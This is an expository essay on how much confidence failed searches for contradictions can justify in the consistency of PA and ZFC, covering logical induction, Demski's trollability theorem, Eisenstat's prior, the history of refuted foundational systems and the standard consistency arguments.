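The remaining doubt about Con(PA) may be tiny. *Logical Induction* shows that the limiting price of any sentence PA doesn't refute is at least *C* × 2^−κ, where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and *C* is a positive constant that depends on the market. If κ were 1,000 for "PA is inconsistent", the theorem would guarantee a doubt of only about *C* × 10^−301. The lower bound on the price of Con(PA) is just as weak, because Con(PA) takes about as many bits to print as its negation. So these bounds allow the price of Con(PA) to end up anywhere from very close to $0 to very close to $1.

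### How little the price of full consistency has to move

No theorem in *Logical Induction* shows that the price of Con(PA) ends up higher than it started. The price of each bounded consistency statement tends to $1, but Con(PA) implies all of these statements, so their prices only put an upper limit on the price of Con(PA). The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense, and we have seen that conditioning a coherent reasoner on a failed search does not change its probabilities.

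Failed searches can still raise the price of Con(PA) while it converges, as they do in Garber's scheme. But if a bounded consistency statement already costs 99.9 cents, conditioning on it raises the price of Con(PA) only slightly, for example from 60 cents to about 60.06 cents.

The prices of bounded consistency statements rise long before the searches finish, so most failed searches are already expected and add very little confidence. Another theorem implies that the difference between today's price for Con(PA) and today's expectation of its price on a given later day tends to 0. So if the next search is already expected to fail, that failure can't also be expected to raise the price of Con(PA) much.

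This resembles the earlier example of a reasoner who began with a credence of 0.5 and could never exceed 0.833, except that here nothing guarantees even the initial rise. We also can't require the price of every true Π1 sentence to tend to $1, because by the Sawin–Demski theorem this would conflict with other properties of logical inductors.

### No guarantee on any particular day

Even the results about bounded consistency only describe long-run behavior. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it remains a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* gives the example of setting every price on day 23 to 0. We could also price every bounded consistency statement at 0 for the first 10^100 days. The market would still satisfy all the theorems, but it would be useless to anyone consulting it.

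There is also no computable upper limit on how long a theorem's price can take to get close to $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price had to be within that margin of $1 if the sentence was a theorem. The price of a non-theorem stays away from $1 in the long run, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem of PA by waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline, but no such program can exist.

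For the specific algorithm in *Logical Induction*, the inequalities in the proof do limit how much money each trader can make. A trader that is *k*-th on the list and never risks more than $1 gains less than 3 × 2^(*k*+1) dollars. Suppose such a trader buys underpriced bounded consistency statements and makes 10 cents on each. Even if it were only 100th on the list, the limit would allow about 7.6 × 10^31 successful bets. The limit also can't be used to work out when the last of these bargains will occur.

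Garrabrant and colleagues left the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem. They also acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", so even with a list of the prices, it would be hard to tell how much a particular failed search had contributed to them.

### Whether Con(PA) needs a good probability

People who discuss logical induction disagree about whether it matters that the price of Con(PA) is loosely constrained. Some hold that only statements about actual computations need good probabilities. For instance, the law that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* covers infinitely many cases, but each time we use it, we apply it to two particular numbers. Similarly, anyone who relies on PA uses proofs of some finite length, and a bounded consistency statement covers all the proofs they use.

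*Logical Induction* partly concedes this point by accepting the objection that its theorem about bounded consistency is about computations that search for contradictions, not about the consistency of the axioms. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the algorithm as a prediction market that pays when a theorem prover proves a sentence. If PA is consistent, a theorem prover for PA never proves Con(PA) or its negation, so a bet on either would never pay out. On this view, it is hard to say what would be wrong with pricing such a bet at 30 cents.

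Others reply that people do have opinions about Con(PA) and are willing to bet on it. People also bet on P ≠ NP without knowing whether the usual axioms settle it. No program can sort all sentences into those that PA settles and those it doesn't, so we can't set aside the unsettled ones before assigning probabilities. A mathematician who asks how likely Goldbach's conjecture is to be true wants an answer whether or not PA settles it.

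I think the first view is right about the risk of relying on PA. If we only want to know whether anyone will ever write down a contradiction, a bounded consistency statement with a large enough *n* will do, because people can write only so many symbols. But if the limiting price of Con(PA) were 30 cents, no general claim that implies Con(PA), such as Con(ZFC), could have a higher limiting price. A market could satisfy all the theorems above and still give such claims prices that nearly all mathematicians would consider too low.

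Mathematicians base their opinions on more than failed searches. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield complained that logical induction does little to explain where a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture comes from. A logical inductor cannot be directed to look for evidence about one particular question. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, replied that if mathematicians have some procedure for repeatedly making accurate judgements before a proof exists, then presumably a polynomial-time trader can use it too. The market's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as those judgements.

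This reply works well for conjectures that someone eventually proves or refutes, because the trader makes money when its judgements are right. It works less well for Con(PA). A trader with good mathematical judgement could get rich by betting on other sentences and use the money to push the price of Con(PA) up, but another trader could make the same bets, become equally rich, and push the price down. If PA is consistent, no theorem the deductive process produces will ever show which of them was right.

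## A reasoner misled by true theorems

In a logical inductor, the price of Con(PA) converges whatever order the theorems arrive in. A reasoner that updates on each new theorem by Bayes' theorem has no such guarantee. Demski proved that if such a reasoner's probabilities are computable, it is "trollable", meaning that someone can push its credence in an undecided sentence as close to 0 or 1 as they like, and then back again, by showing it only true theorems.

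### Ten theorems that take even odds to 1 in 1,024

The simplest version of the proof is mostly Scott Garrabrant's. Let P be a probability assignment that a program can compute and that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose also that P gives a positive probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute. (Demski requires this only for theorems.)

The proof uses the fact that if PA is consistent, no program that always halts can answer yes to every theorem of PA and no to every sentence PA refutes, whatever it answers for other sentences. Suppose a program S could do this. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "S answers no to D". If S answers no to D, PA can prove this by tracing S's steps, so D is a theorem and S should have answered yes. If S answers yes, PA can prove that too, so PA refutes D and S should have answered no.

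Let *x* be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Some theorem *t* must have probability at most 1/2 given *x*. Otherwise every theorem would have probability above 1/2 given *x*, and every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing P(*s* | *x*) for any sentence *s* and checking whether it exceeds 1/2.

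Since *t* is a theorem, "*x* implies *t*" is a theorem too. Someone now shows the reasoner a proof of "*x* implies *t*" without mentioning that *t* is true in any case. The reasoner discards the cases in which *x* is true and *t* is false, and keeps all the cases in which *x* is false. This gives

new odds on *x* = P(*x* and *t*) / P(not-*x*) = P(*t* | *x*) × old odds,

so the odds on *x* at least halve.

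The new probabilities meet the same conditions as the old ones, so the trick works again with another theorem. If a reasoner starts at even odds, its credence in *x* is at most 1/3 after one theorem, 1/5 after two and 1/1,025 after ten. Each theorem of the form "not-*x* implies *t*", where *t* has a probability of at most 1/2 given not-*x*, at least doubles the odds of *x*, so enough of them will make the reasoner nearly certain of *x*. A program can find suitable theorems by listing the theorems of PA and computing the probability of each.

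The table shows what goes wrong when the reasoner initially treats *x* and *t* as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2.

| Case | At first | After learning "*x* implies *t*" | After also learning *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *t* | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| *x* and not-*t* | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| not-*x* and *t* | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| not-*x* and not-*t* | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Credence in *x* | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

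Learning *t* itself undoes the damage. But there are always more theorems that the reasoner doubts, so the manipulator never runs out.

People sometimes react to theorems in a similar way. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, and learning this can make someone trust the axiom less. That reaction is at least understandable, because the strange result depends on the axiom, whereas in Demski's proof *t* is unrelated to *x*.

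The manipulation also works on sentences that PA can settle, as long as the reasoner hasn't seen a proof. Even if ZFC is consistent, someone could make the reasoner nearly certain that ZFC proves a contradiction in at most 10^100 symbols.

### Failed searches as selected evidence

A failed search for contradictions changes the odds in the same way as the manipulator's theorems. Let *x* be Con(T) and *t* be Con_n(T). If a complete search up to *n* symbols finds no contradiction, then "not-Con(T) implies Con_n(T)" is a theorem, so any contradiction in T is longer than *n* symbols. Learning this theorem multiplies the odds on Con(T) by 1/P(Con_n(T) | not-Con(T)), which is the factor 1/(1 − *d*) from the original updating rule.

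A supporter of T could therefore show one reasoner only theorems of the form "not-Con(T) implies *t*", while an opponent shows another only theorems of the form "Con(T) implies *t*". Both would be telling the truth, yet the reasoners could become nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes an everyday version of the problem. Someone is hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The seller points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The seller has to tell the truth but can leave things out. A sensible buyer would consider both what the stamp indicates and what the seller would have said about an empty box.

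How a report was selected also matters for searches. Suppose a reasoner gives T a probability of 0.5 of being consistent. It gives 0.2 to a shortest contradiction of at most 1,000 symbols, 0.2 to one of 1,001 to 2,000, and 0.1 to a longer one. Someone truthfully reports that T has no contradiction of at most 1,000 symbols. Taken at face value, the report raises the credence in consistency to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. But if the reasoner knows that this person searched up to 2,000 symbols and always reports the strongest clean result, it can infer that there is a contradiction of 1,001 to 2,000 symbols, and its credence in consistency should fall to 0.

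The detection probability *d* therefore gives the right weight only if the searcher would have reported a contradiction and didn't decide what to report after seeing the results. With ZFC, concealment is a minor worry, since a contradiction would make its discoverer famous. A bigger worry is that mathematicians choose proofs because they find them interesting, which may lead them away from where a contradiction would be.

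### Why predicting the source is not enough

A natural reply to Demski is that the reasoner should consider how someone chose the theorems. A participant in a MIRI discussion compared this to estimating the colours in a ball pit, where a handful of red balls is weaker evidence about the pit if the person picking them was looking for red. A reasoner that expected to see theorems unfavourable to *x* wouldn't need to lower its probability for *x* much when they appeared. Demski liked the idea but hadn't found a good way to model it.

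*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* shows that accurate prediction doesn't solve the problem. The manipulator can simply go through all the theorems of PA, *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, and show the reasoner "*x* implies *t*₁", "*x* implies *t*₂" and so on. After *n* of these, the odds on *x* are

old odds × P(*t*₁ and *t*₂ and … and *t*_*n* | *x*).

Some theorem has a probability of at most 1/2 given *x*. The same argument, applied to *x* together with that theorem, gives another theorem with a probability of at most 1/2 given both. The two theorems together have a probability of at most 1/4 given *x*, three have at most 1/8, and so on. The manipulator's list eventually includes all of them, so the odds on *x* tend to 0.

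This would still happen even if the reasoner knew exactly which short program produces the list and had far more computing power than the manipulator. To avoid it, the reasoner would have to become confident in the remaining theorems so quickly that the product stayed above 0, which no computable P of this kind can do. The reasoner would be safe if it proved every theorem before the manipulator reached it, in an order the manipulator couldn't influence. But its probabilities would then depend on its own order of proofs, which might be just as misleading by accident.

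Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that the swings occur because no computable probabilities agree with all the consequences of a theory like PA. The reasoner's prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis for the evidence to favour. Gaifman and Snir's reasoners could converge on the truth about coin tosses because they already knew all of arithmetic.

### Eisenstat's prior

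Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior to which Demski's result does not apply. MIRI (2018) presented it as a Bayesian solution to one of the basic problems that had led researchers to non-Bayesian methods such as logical induction.

As in Demski's random theories, the construction in *An Untrollable Mathematician* draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence positive weight. But it checks only for conflicts that follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A computer can find all of these with truth tables, so the process needs no halting oracle.

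Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the accepted sentences as the order in which the reasoner learns theorems. When the reasoner learns its fifth theorem, *s*, it conditions on "the fifth sentence is *s*" rather than only on *s* being true. Later sentences are then fresh draws from μ, subject to consistency with the first five.

As long as *x* is undecided, the next sentence is therefore *x* with probability at least μ(*x*), so the credence in *x* can't fall below μ(*x*), whatever theorems the reasoner has seen. For the same reason, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not-*x*).

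Suppose the reasoner has seen ten theorems of the form "*x* implies *t*", each with a different *t*. For simplicity, suppose also that all later draws come from *x*, the ten sentences *t* and their negations, with equal weights. The process accepts *x* if it draws *x* before it accepts not-*x* or the negation of any *t*, which has a probability of about 0.091. Ordinary conditioning on these theorems would have lowered the credence in *x* from 0.5 to below 0.001.

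The credence in *x* also converges. Suppose μ(*x*) is 0.01, and choose a finite set of sentences, including *x*, that leaves out less than 0.00001 of the total weight. Until *x* is decided, each draw is more than a thousand times as likely to be *x* as to be a sentence outside the set. So the probability that an outside sentence is drawn before *x* is below 0.001.

There are only finitely many ways to label the sentences in the set true or false, so after enough theorems the reasoner has ruled out every labelling that the theorems will ever rule out. Later theorems can affect *x* only through sentences outside the set, so they can't move its probability by more than 0.001. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

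The limit depends on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, but not on their order. A manipulator who must eventually show every theorem can therefore only delay the reasoner from reaching the limit, but one who can withhold some theorems forever may still change the limit, for example by showing "*x* implies *t*" and never revealing *t*.

### Sentences that can still swing widely

One objection is that these bounds protect very few sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For all the others, the bounds allow the credence to fall below 1% or rise above 99%, or both. Choosing a different margin changes only the number of protected sentences.

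Such swings can happen. Let *x* be a very long sentence with a tiny weight, and let the manipulator show ten theorems "*x* implies *t*" in which each *t* is short and as likely to come up as its negation. The process will almost certainly decide all ten short sentences before it draws *x* or not-*x*. If the short sentences are otherwise unrelated, the probability that all ten come out true, leaving *x* possible, is 1/1,024, and *x* then has an even chance. The credence in *x* therefore falls to about 1/2,048, slightly lower than with ordinary conditioning.

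A designer could protect Con(ZFC) by giving it a large weight. But there are infinitely many bounded consistency statements for ZFC, and their weights have to shrink towards 0. The designer can therefore usefully protect only finitely many of them, although there is no obvious reason to treat those differently from the rest.

Eisenstat's reasoner also doesn't recognise when it is being manipulated. After a thousand hand-picked theorems, it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ. In effect, it treats mathematical facts as if someone were choosing them one at a time, although the axioms already fix which sentences are theorems. This makes it hard to express some common mathematical judgements, such as doubting that P = NP because so many of the ways it could have been true have failed.

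### Con(T) after a long failed search

A failed search can raise the credence in consistency under Eisenstat's prior. In the earlier toy language, where C is Con(T) and B is Con_n(T), the credence in C takes the same values as in Demski's time-limited approximation. It falls from 2/3 to 16/27 when the reasoner learns that C implies B, and returns to 2/3 when the failed search establishes B.

With Eisenstat's prior, however, each step is an update by Bayes' theorem. Conditioning on "B comes next" has the same effect as adding B to the axioms, so the two ways of updating no longer conflict. Once the reasoner knows that Con(T) implies Con_n(T), a search up to *n* symbols that finds no contradiction cannot lower its credence in Con(T).

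But even an endless search can't raise this credence above 1 − μ(not-Con(T)). If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, its probabilities tend to those of Demski's exact process started from the axioms of PA with the same μ, so the same doubt about Con(PA) remains.

A longer search also raises confidence less than one would expect. After a million clean checks, the reasoner is no more confident about the next one than the logical connections between the sentences require, because it always expects draws from the same μ. Hahn lists the ability to learn from frequencies among the properties a good prior should have, but neither Eisenstat's prior nor Demski's has this ability.

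*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to add it by drawing programs that act as rules. Each program reads the list of sentences so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a time limit. The process discards programs that reject the actual record or that reject both a sentence and its negation. When the remaining programs disagree about whether a sentence or its negation should come next, the total weight on each side determines the odds. A program that accepted every bounded consistency statement for T and rejected their negations would survive every check that found no contradiction. Programs that had predicted a contradiction would drop out, and the reasoner could come to expect that further checks would find none.

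The proposal still has problems. A rule may work for a long time and then reject both a sentence and its negation, so the process has to drop the rule. The reasoner can foresee this, so it may become nearly certain that a rule which has always held will one day fail. One rule with this problem forbids the list from containing a sentence together with premises that refute it, so the reasoner could come to expect a contradiction in the list even though none has appeared so far.

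## The record of proposed foundations since Frege

Since the 1890s, logicians have proposed several foundations for mathematics that turned out to be inconsistent, and in most cases someone found the contradiction within ten years. No one has found a contradiction in ZFC in more than a century. A reasoner that could learn from frequencies might try to estimate the probability that ZFC is consistent from how long the earlier contradictions took to find.

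### Frege's *Grundgesetze*

The German logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic alone and published the first volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic) in 1893. In Frege's system, every condition that the language can express determines a concept. Every concept F has an extension, ext(F), which is roughly the class of all objects that fall under F. Extensions are also objects, so they can fall under concepts.

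Frege's Axiom V, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* explains, makes two extensions identical exactly when the same objects fall under both concepts:

ext(F) = ext(G) if and only if, for every *x*, F(*x*) holds exactly when G(*x*) holds.

Let R be the concept "*x* is the extension of some concept that *x* does not fall under", and let *r* be ext(R). Does *r* fall under R?

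Suppose *r* falls under R. Then *r* is the extension of some concept F that *r* does not fall under. F and R have the same extension, so by Axiom V the same objects fall under both. Since *r* does not fall under F, it does not fall under R either, which contradicts the supposition.

So *r* does not fall under R. But *r* is the extension of R, a concept it does not fall under, so by the definition of R, *r* does fall under R. Frege's system proves both sentences.

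Bertrand Russell found the paradox in the late spring of 1901 and wrote to Frege about it on 16 June 1902. In the letter, reproduced in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 53946*, Russell said he had known the *Grundgesetze* for a year and a half but had only now found time to study it thoroughly. He said he agreed with Frege "in all essentials" and had met a difficulty at just one point. The second volume of the *Grundgesetze* was already at the printer, and Frege hastily added an appendix about the contradiction.

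The contradiction in Frege's system went unnoticed for nine years, although its proof takes only a few lines. For about the last of those years, Russell had Frege's book and knew the paradox. The delay seems to have been due more to the lack of a close reader with the right idea than to the difficulty of deriving the contradiction.

### Contradictions in later systems

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, tried to block Russell's paradox in *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (1932) by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. He did not know whether his axioms were free from contradiction, and proposed to seek "at least an empirical answer" by working out their consequences, so that a failure to find a contradiction would count as evidence of consistency.

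The search succeeded instead. According to Seldin (2008), in *The Logic of Curry and Church*, Church very soon found a contradiction in the original axioms and published a modified list in 1933. Two doctoral students, Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, then showed that the modified system was inconsistent too. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that they suspected this in the autumn of 1933, established it in the spring of 1934 and published it in 1935. (Seldin puts the proof in late 1934.)

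Kleene and Rosser derived a version of Richard's paradox in Church's system. The paradox starts with a list of all the numerical functions that a language can define, and a new function whose value at *n* is one more than the value of the *n*-th function at *n*. The new function differs from every function on the list, but the language can define it, so it should be on the list. The derivation used much of the arithmetic that Kleene had developed in the system for his thesis. Church had hoped that Gödel's second theorem might not apply to his system, and Kleene remarks that he was right. The system is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency.

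In 1942 Haskell Curry published a much simpler contradiction for systems of this kind, so the first contradiction found is evidently not always the simplest. *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus* (Rosser 1984) gives it in a few lines. For any sentence A, such a system can form a sentence Φ that is equivalent to "Φ implies A". Φ implies itself, so Φ implies that Φ implies A. Assuming Φ twice is the same as assuming it once, so Φ implies A. That makes Φ true, so A follows, whatever A is.

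In 1934, Curry published a theory about which types of object a function accepts and returns. Rosser reports that some natural axioms in this theory led to a contradiction, which Curry published only in 1955. That same year, Edward Cogan based a system on Curry's logic, and Titgemeyer refuted it in 1961.

The system in W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) was inconsistent because a paradox that Cesare Burali-Forti had published in 1897 could be derived in it. An ordinal number measures the length of a well-ordering, an ordering in which every non-empty collection has a least member. Each ordinal should be the length of the sequence of ordinals before it. nLab's *Burali-Forti's paradox* explains that if there is a set of all ordinals, it is well-ordered, so its length is itself an ordinal, Ω. Then Ω belongs to the set and has to come before itself.

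*Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox* (Forster 2026) traces the fault to an axiom that let Quine define a set by referring to all classes, including those too large to be members of anything. Quine probably wanted the axiom because it made the natural numbers a set and allowed induction for every property. But it did the same for the ordinals, which was enough to derive the paradox. Rosser published the derivation in 1942, and Roger Lyndon found it independently. Hao Wang worked out the repair that Quine adopted in the second edition.

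Per Martin-Löf made a related mistake in 1971, in a theory that sorts mathematical objects into types. One of its axioms said that there was a type of all types, which was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction, which Palmgren describes as a variant of Burali-Forti's. Martin-Löf dropped the axiom and thanked Girard in *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types* for finding the paradox.

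William Reinhardt proposed a new axiom for set theory rather than a complete foundation. It asserts that some map from the universe of sets into itself preserves the truth of every statement about sets but sends at least one set to a different set. Hamkins (2011), in *Kunen Inconsistency*, presents this as the natural limit of a series of ever stronger axioms already under study. Solovay (2003), in *Platonism and Formalism (fwd)*, forwarded a letter in which Kenneth Kunen recalled that he had at first proved only that the axiom contradicts the generalized continuum hypothesis. Solovay wrote back in 1969 to ask whether the axiom might simply be inconsistent, and in 1971 Kunen published a proof that it is inconsistent with ZFC.

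The proof of Kunen's result doesn't follow the pattern of the older paradoxes. Let κ be the first ordinal that *j* moves, so κ is not a value of *j*, and let λ be the limit of κ, *j*(κ), *j*(*j*(κ)) and so on. By the axiom of choice, there is a function *f* from infinite sequences of ordinals below λ to ordinals below λ that takes every value below λ on the sequences drawn from any subset of λ as large as λ. Since *j*(*f*) has the same property, it must take the value κ on some sequence of values of *j*. But on such sequences it takes only values of *j*, which contradicts the choice of κ.

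The table gives the delay for each system, counted to publication except for Russell's letter.

| System | Proposed | Refuted | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's *Grundgesetze* | 1893 | 1902 | 9 |
| Church's logic | 1932 | 1935 | 3 |
| Curry's axioms for functions | 1934 | 1955 | 21 |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | 1942 | 2 |
| Cogan's system | 1955 | 1961 | 6 |
| Reinhardt's axiom with ZFC | by 1969 | 1971 | about 2 |
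| Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | 1972 | about 1 |

### New Foundations, a suspect that was consistent

Three years before *Mathematical Logic*, Quine had proposed a simpler system, now called New Foundations or NF. Its only objects are sets, and it has two kinds of axiom. Sets with the same members are identical, and every "stratified" condition determines a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine's New Foundations* defines a condition as stratified if we can number its variables so that whenever "*u* is a member of *v*" occurs in it, the number of *v* is one higher than the number of *u*, and variables joined by an equals sign get the same number.

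Russell's condition, "*x* is not a member of *x*", is not stratified, because *x* would need a number one higher than its own. The condition "*x* = *x*" is stratified, so NF has a set of everything. It also has a set of all ordinals. NF avoids Burali-Forti's paradox because the principle that each ordinal is the length of the sequence of ordinals before it is not stratified, so the usual proof by induction fails. That principle holds in ZFC, which has no set of all ordinals.

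Logicians had reason to suspect that the rule about numbering variables in Quine's New Foundations (NF) would not block every paradox. Rosser's 1939 paper *On the consistency of Quine's New foundations for mathematical logic* described a deliberate search for a contradiction and explained why each method had failed. Rosser tested a stronger system, NF with an extra rule of inference, and argued that a contradiction there would be just as damaging to NF. Three years later he found a contradiction in the system of Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, which adds classes to NF. According to Forster, that result contributed to a "cloud of suspicion" over NF, although the faulty axiom was about classes, which NF does not have.

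In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that NF refutes the axiom of choice. Choice isn't an axiom of NF, so this was not a contradiction in NF. But if someone had added choice in 1937, as many mathematicians would have wanted to, the resulting system would have been inconsistent, and the contradiction would have gone unfound for 16 years despite Rosser's search. In the late 1960s Ronald Jensen proved the consistency of a slightly weaker system, which allows many different objects without members. Nobody managed to extend the proof to NF.

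Forster (2010), in *NF at (Nearly) 75*, wrote that NF might be consistent, "for all we know", and called the amount of attention it had received surprisingly small. He also discussed a reason to doubt that NF is consistent. The known way of building models with a universal set starts with ordinary sets and reinterprets what counts as a member. Richard Kaye suspected that no such construction would work for NF. If Kaye was right, and if ordinary set theory can construct everything that mathematics can, then NF has no model and is inconsistent.

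NF turned out to be consistent. Randall Holmes showed in 1995 that NF is consistent if another theory, which lacks the axiom of choice, is consistent. *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent* (Holmes 2015) presents a proof that uses ordinary set theory to build a model of that other theory. Sky Wilshaw finished checking the proof in Lean in 2024, 87 years after Quine proposed NF.

Before the proof, the failed search had justified believing that a short contradiction along familiar lines was unlikely, since logicians could say at which step Russell's and Burali-Forti's arguments failed in NF. But Specker's theorem was a good reason not to be much more confident than that, because it showed that NF had important consequences that experts could miss for 16 years. Forster's caution in 2010 looks right even though NF is consistent. A model settled the question, and since ordinary set theory supplies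 that model, NF's consistency can't be used as independent evidence for ZFC.

### The tempting calculation

Suppose that contradictions are discovered with a half-life of three years, so that half of those still hidden are found in each three-year period. ZFC took roughly its present form in 1922, when Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem proposed adding the axiom of replacement to Ernst Zermelo's earlier list. By 2026 it had gone 104 years, or about 35 half-lives, without a known contradiction. The chance that a contradiction would have stayed hidden that long is about 2^−35, or roughly 1 in 30 billion.

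This number is 1 − *d* in the updating rule, so the failed search multiplies the odds on consistency by about 30 billion. Someone who initially thought ZFC was a thousand times more likely to be inconsistent than consistent would end up with odds of about 30 million to 1 in favour of consistency.

The same calculation for NF would have given a chance of about 1 in 21 million that a contradiction could go undetected from 1937 to 2010. Forster, who knew the system as well as almost anyone, was not that confident that NF was consistent.

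One fault is that the answer depends strongly on which cases are included. If contradictions come to light at a constant rate, the average delay in the record is the natural estimate of the true average. Without Curry's axioms and Cogan's system, that estimate is 3.4 years, and the chance that a contradiction in ZFC would have escaped notice is 1 in 19 trillion. Including them raises the estimate to 6.3 years and the chance to 1 in 15 million.

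An eighth case may soon join the seven in the table. Kunen's refutation of Reinhardt's axiom uses the axiom of choice, and set theorists have long wondered whether Reinhardt's axiom is consistent without choice. McCallum (2017) announced a proof that it is not, in *The choiceless cardinals are inconsistent*, but withdrew it because of a flaw in the first lemma. *Inconsistency of Reinhardt Cardinals with ZF* (McCallum 2026) presents a new proof. If that proof is correct, the contradiction stayed hidden for at least 57 years. Including it would raise the average delay to 12.6 years and increase the chance for ZFC by a factor of 4,000, to about 1 in 3,800.

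### Why more cases would not be enough

The record includes only contradictions that somebody found. The table would look exactly as it does now if there were a hundred inconsistent systems, seven with contradictions that logicians found within 25 years and 93 with contradictions that nobody will find in a thousand years. Some short delays are missing too, since authors throw away drafts that they find to be inconsistent, as Church nearly had to. But only the missing long delays matter for a system that has already lasted a century.

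Nor do we have a reason to expect the same rate of discovery in every system. Suppose that each inconsistent system has its own constant rate, and that the rates vary between systems according to an exponential distribution. The chance that a contradiction stays hidden for *t* years is then

*a* / (*a* + *t*),

where *a* is the time by which half of all contradictions have come to light. With *a* = 3, half of them still come to light within three years, but the chance of one lasting 104 years is 3/107, or about 1 in 36. The contradictions that remain after a few decades are mostly those that were hard to find from the start.

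The seven delays are too few to establish this model, but it fits them at least as well as a single half-life does. It gives each contradiction a 1 in 8 chance of lasting 21 years, as Curry's did, and one of the seven lasted that long. A fixed half-life of three years gives each contradiction a 1 in 128 chance, and the chance that at least one of the seven would last that long is about 5%. The two models give the same probability for the first three years, but their probabilities for ZFC differ by a factor of nearly a billion.

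The refuted systems are also too similar to count as seven separate observations. Frege, Quine and Martin-Löf each allowed a collection so large that it led to Russell's or Burali-Forti's paradox, and Church and Curry allowed functions to apply to themselves. After 1905, logicians could test a new system against a stock of known paradoxes, so the short delays before refutation mostly reflect how quickly they could adapt one of them.

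ZFC has already passed that test. Zermelo published the original axioms in 1908, when the paradoxes were well known, and chose them partly to avoid those paradoxes. If ZFC is inconsistent, finding the contradiction will probably take a new idea. Kunen's refutation is the only one in the table that clearly needed more than a variation on an old paradox, and one case is not enough to estimate a half-life.

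Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort. Russell had known of the *Grundgesetze* for a year and a half before he studied it properly, whereas Church and two exceptional students were working on Church's system almost immediately. Far more people have worked in ZFC than in all the refuted systems together. For this reason alone, the calculation may understate the case for ZFC's consistency, although few of those people were looking for contradictions.

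People must also recognise a contradiction when they see one. Forster notes that when Burali-Forti's argument appeared, some readers took it as a proof that the ordinals can't all be compared in size. They blamed a serious problem on the harmless assumption that they can be.

The most damaging possibility is a contradiction whose shortest proof is far too long for anyone to find. Suppose we think that if ZFC is inconsistent, there is a 1% chance that its contradiction is of this kind, and that any other contradiction would come to light with a half-life of three years. The chance that a century of work would miss an existing contradiction is then

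0.01 + 0.99 × 2^−35,

which is 1% for all practical purposes. The failed search multiplies the odds on consistency by 100 instead of 30 billion, and another century of it would add almost nothing. Nearly all of the first factor of 100 would have built up within about 30 years, so on these assumptions the search had done most of its work by the 1950s.

We can't tell from the history of refuted systems whether 1% is the right figure, because ZFC would have the same record whether it was consistent or had a contradiction that nobody could find. Someone who puts the figure at one in a billion needs a reason to think that any contradiction in ZFC's axioms would show up quickly, or that the axioms describe something real and so can't contradict each other.

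## Why mathematicians trust arithmetic and set theory

Most mathematicians who believe that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent believe it because they think its axioms are true, not because searches for a contradiction have failed. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfy every axiom, and the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem of PA is true. PA therefore can't prove a false statement such as 0 = 1, which it could prove if it were inconsistent.

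On this argument, failed searches can add little confidence that a system is consistent. Anyone who is 99% sure that the axioms of PA are true must be at least 99% sure that PA is consistent before any search, so a failed search can raise that confidence by at most one percentage point.

### What the model argument assumes

Chow (2018) explains in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that ZFC can prove the consistency of PA, and that much weaker axioms are enough. By the usual standards of mathematics, that settles the matter. But in a 2010 lecture, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said that he seriously suspected someone might one day find a contradiction in PA, and that the standard consistency proofs had not convinced him.

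The model argument assumes that the numbers go on forever. A doubter has to grant something like this anyway, because the definition of PA already allows formulas and proofs of any length. The argument also assumes that every formula of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z* there is a *w* …", with any number of alternations, is definitely true or false of each number. PA has an induction axiom for each of these formulas. As Voevodsky noted, no program can work out their truth values in general. If some of the formulas have no definite meaning, then neither does the claim that their induction axioms are true.

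People who find such formulas clear usually accept the argument, and they needn't believe that numbers exist as abstract objects. The logician Solomon Feferman rejected that belief and still found the argument completely convincing. But the argument can't help anyone who doubts PA because they doubt those formulas.

### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen published a consistency proof for PA that replaces this assumption with one about ordinals. The ordinals he needed can be written as finite sums of powers of ω, where ω is larger than every natural number. An example is ω^2 + ω + ω + 3. The largest powers come first, and an exponent can itself be such a sum. To compare two sums, we look at the first place where they differ. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one larger than all of these sums, so it comes after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

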